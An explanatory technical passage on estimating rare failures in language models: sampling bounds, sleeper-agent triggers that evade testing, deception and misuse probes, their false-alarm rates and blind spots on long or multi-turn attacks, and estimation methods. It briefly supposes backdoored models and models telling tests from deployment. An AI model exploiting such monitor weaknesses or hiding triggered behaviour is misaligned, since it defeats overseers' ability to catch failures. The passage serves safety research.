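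At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day. Bounding the rate at one in a billion would take three billion inputs without a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a sample in which an output never occurs can't show whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The inputs also have to be independent. If the 10,000 prompts come from 20 templates and the network treats all prompts from a template alike, she has in effect tested only 20 inputs, and the bound rises to about 14 per cent.

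The bound also applies only while the distribution stays the same. Let f(x) be 1 if the network fails on input x and 0 otherwise, and let the probability of each input change from p(x) to p′(x). If no input becomes more than c times as likely, then

Σ p′(x) f(x) ≤ c Σ p(x) f(x)

With c = 100, a bound of 3 in 10,000 becomes 3 per cent. If some inputs could not have occurred in the test, no finite c exists and the test gives no bound.

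A "sleeper agent" that misbehaves when its input says the year is 2024 can show no failures in testing and still fail often in use. If 1 test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 will contain no trigger about 90 per cent of the time. If 1 input in 10 later contains it, the failure rate rises to 10 per cent. An upper bound on the failure rate calculated from the sample can be correct for the test distribution, but it does not apply to the later one.

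More testing may not help if the network can tell a test from a real situation. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says a highly intelligent system might be able to do this, and gives that as a reason to study a model's internals.

### When most alarms are false

A probe can watch for rare behaviour while a model is in use, but its error rates have to be very low. Take a probe that detects 99 per cent of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones, and suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, 100 are deceptive and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags about 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 per cent, are true. In general,

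share of alarms that are true = πS / (πS + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of answers that are deceptive, S the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. Catching every deceptive answer would hardly change the result. For half the alarms to be true, F would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. A test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers hides the problem, because 99 per cent of the alarms are then true.

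False alarms matter less if an alarm only triggers a closer check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, which looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a stronger classifier, and the combined system marked 0.05 per cent of all traffic for refusal, or about 1 in 110 of the exchanges the probe had escalated. These figures don't show how many of the marked exchanges were harmful, or how many harmful ones the probe missed.

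AUROC only measures how well a probe ranks cases, so it is a poor guide to performance at such low false-alarm rates. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8 per cent of agent runs that contained falsification when its threshold flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 per cent when it flagged 1 per cent. These figures make the probe look better than it is, because the false-alarm rate is per turn and the detection rate is per run. If errors were independent, a 1 per cent rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 18 per cent of honest 20-turn runs.

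### Probes on shifted data

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's threshold on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and then tested it on data that differed from both the training and the validation sets. Some of the prompts were close to a million tokens long. These are some of their results, in per cent:

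| Probe | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 9.40 | 1.34 | 29.34 |
| Highest-scoring token, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 9.51 | 0.0 | 20.85 |
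| Highest-scoring window of 10 tokens | 0.7 | 1.23 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 |

The linear probe misses nearly all the long attacks because it averages over every token. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but creates a multiple-testing problem. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one such score. Averaging over short windows before taking the maximum kept both missed attacks and false alarms low on long prompts, though the probe still missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks.

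Training on long prompts also worked, but it took 22 times the resources. No probe or prompted language model was best on every kind of data, so a good result on one kind of shift is weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, attributes the fragility of deception probes to narrow training data. After training on text in varied styles, probes on two Gemma 3 models had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of training. This is good evidence that the original probes were partly detecting style. It is weaker evidence that the probes would work as alarms, since the falsification probe also had an AUROC of 0.979 but missed most cases at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

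The network can change as well as its inputs. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), updating a model while keeping the old probe and threshold changed the false-alarm rate but had little effect on AUROC. For example, if scores on harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. If an update raises all scores, harmless and harmful, by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4 per cent, but AUROC stays the same because the ranking of the prompts does not change.

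Not every update has this effect. When Qwen2.5-7B became Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the false-alarm rate stayed within a factor of two. The paper recommends re-estimating the rate after each update on a trusted set of harmless prompts, a check that detected most of the damaging updates. Counting false alarms directly would take about 9,900 prompts to measure a 1 per cent rate to within a tenth of its value. The check instead uses the mean and spread of the scores, which takes fewer prompts but requires an assumption about the shape of the score distribution.

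### Estimating events too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton tried to estimate the probability of an output that ordinary sampling would almost never produce, namely that a transformer would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial input distributions, in which every token is drawn independently. They used more than 4 billion runs per distribution to select target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

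Importance sampling looks for inputs that cause the event and corrects for having looked:

1. Choose a new input distribution q that makes the event more likely.
2. Draw inputs from q and run the network on them.
3. Count each occurrence as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p is the original distribution.
4. Average over all the draws.

For example, suppose only one input causes the event, and its probability is one in a million under p and one in ten under q. Each occurrence then counts as 0.00001. The input appears in about a tenth of the draws, so the average is about 0.000001, which is the event's probability under p.

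Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. One uses gradients to adjust the token probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

If the search finds no input that causes the event, importance sampling returns zero, even if such inputs exist. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find one. The better of the two versions works as follows:

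1. Run n ordinary inputs and record the final representation of each.
2. Choose a direction that favours the target token, and split every representation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b, so that a and b are uncorrelated.
3. Pair every a with every b to make n² artificial representations.
4. Report the share of these for which the target token wins.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial representations, enough to detect probabilities near one in a billion. But uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a is large only on inputs where b makes the target token less likely, many of the artificial pairs never occur in the network and the estimate will be too high. The simpler version fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

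Both kinds of importance sampling did better than the extrapolation from pairs, which did better than the normal fit. The normal fit was barely better than always guessing the same number, which is about what ordinary sampling could achieve. However, before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton corrected its estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. A researcher studying a real event too rare to sample would seldom have known probabilities for fitting such a curve.

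Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces a particular output is sometimes hopeless. For example, nobody can find an input for which the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 gives a chosen value, but treating its output as random gives a sensible estimate of the probability of getting that value.

### Estimates from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since tried to do without sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and about 3 million samples are enough for a rough estimate. If they are not independent, the probability could be anywhere from zero to one in a million,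 so a mistake about the structure could change the answer by a factor of a trillion.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for MLPs with random weights. The inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the aim is to find the average output of one particular network. Their method tracks the distribution of the activations through the layers:

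1. Start with the mean and covariance of the inputs, which are known.
2. At each weight matrix W, change the mean from m to Wm and the covariance from C to WCWᵀ.
3. At each activation function, approximate the new mean and covariance. For instance, a ReLU unit whose input is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average output of about 0.4s.
4. Continue to the last layer and report its mean.

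More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. To reach a typical error of ε on a network of width n, sampling needs computing time proportional to n²/ε², while the best new method needs time proportional to n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a sufficiently small ε.

In the experiments in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which used ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions of mechanistic estimation beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

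The advantage was greater for rare events. The team made the last unit output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was the probability that the input exceeded 3. Using as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, the method had a relative error below 30 per cent for probabilities of around 2 in a million. With the same amount of computation, sampling does worse than guessing zero when the probability is below about 1 in 5,700.

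These results do not yet carry over to trained language models. Training can make specific high-order departures from normality important, and the method discards most of them. The method also requires a formula for the input distribution, which nobody has for ordinary text. The Alignment Research Center reports partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, but describes trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

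### Finding one mechanism and excluding others

A researcher can show that a mechanism exists by demonstrating its effect, but to rule out other mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, she has to cover every input and every combination of components. The usual scores hardly help because they are averages. If the error on any input is at most 1, omitting a mechanism that acts on one input in a million adds at most 0.000001 to a circuit's average error.

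In Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda worried about neurons that are dangerous only in combination. Correct descriptions of the single neurons wouldn't reveal that danger. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, too many to check one by one, and frontier models have far more pairs because they have millions of neurons.

In principle, an estimate from a network's weights would include every mechanism, including those nobody has described, but the general method that the Alignment Research Center hopes for would need an explanation of the network's structure as an input. In one of its examples, a network takes n yes-or-no inputs and always outputs 1, but a simple argument from its structure suggests an average of 0. An estimator given only this argument and the outputs for 100 of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations should report 100/2ⁿ, because the argument gives no reason to expect the same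 output for the other combinations. When n is 100, this estimate is practically zero, although the true average is 1. Likewise, an estimated probability of dangerous behaviour could be tiny only because the explanation left out the mechanism responsible.
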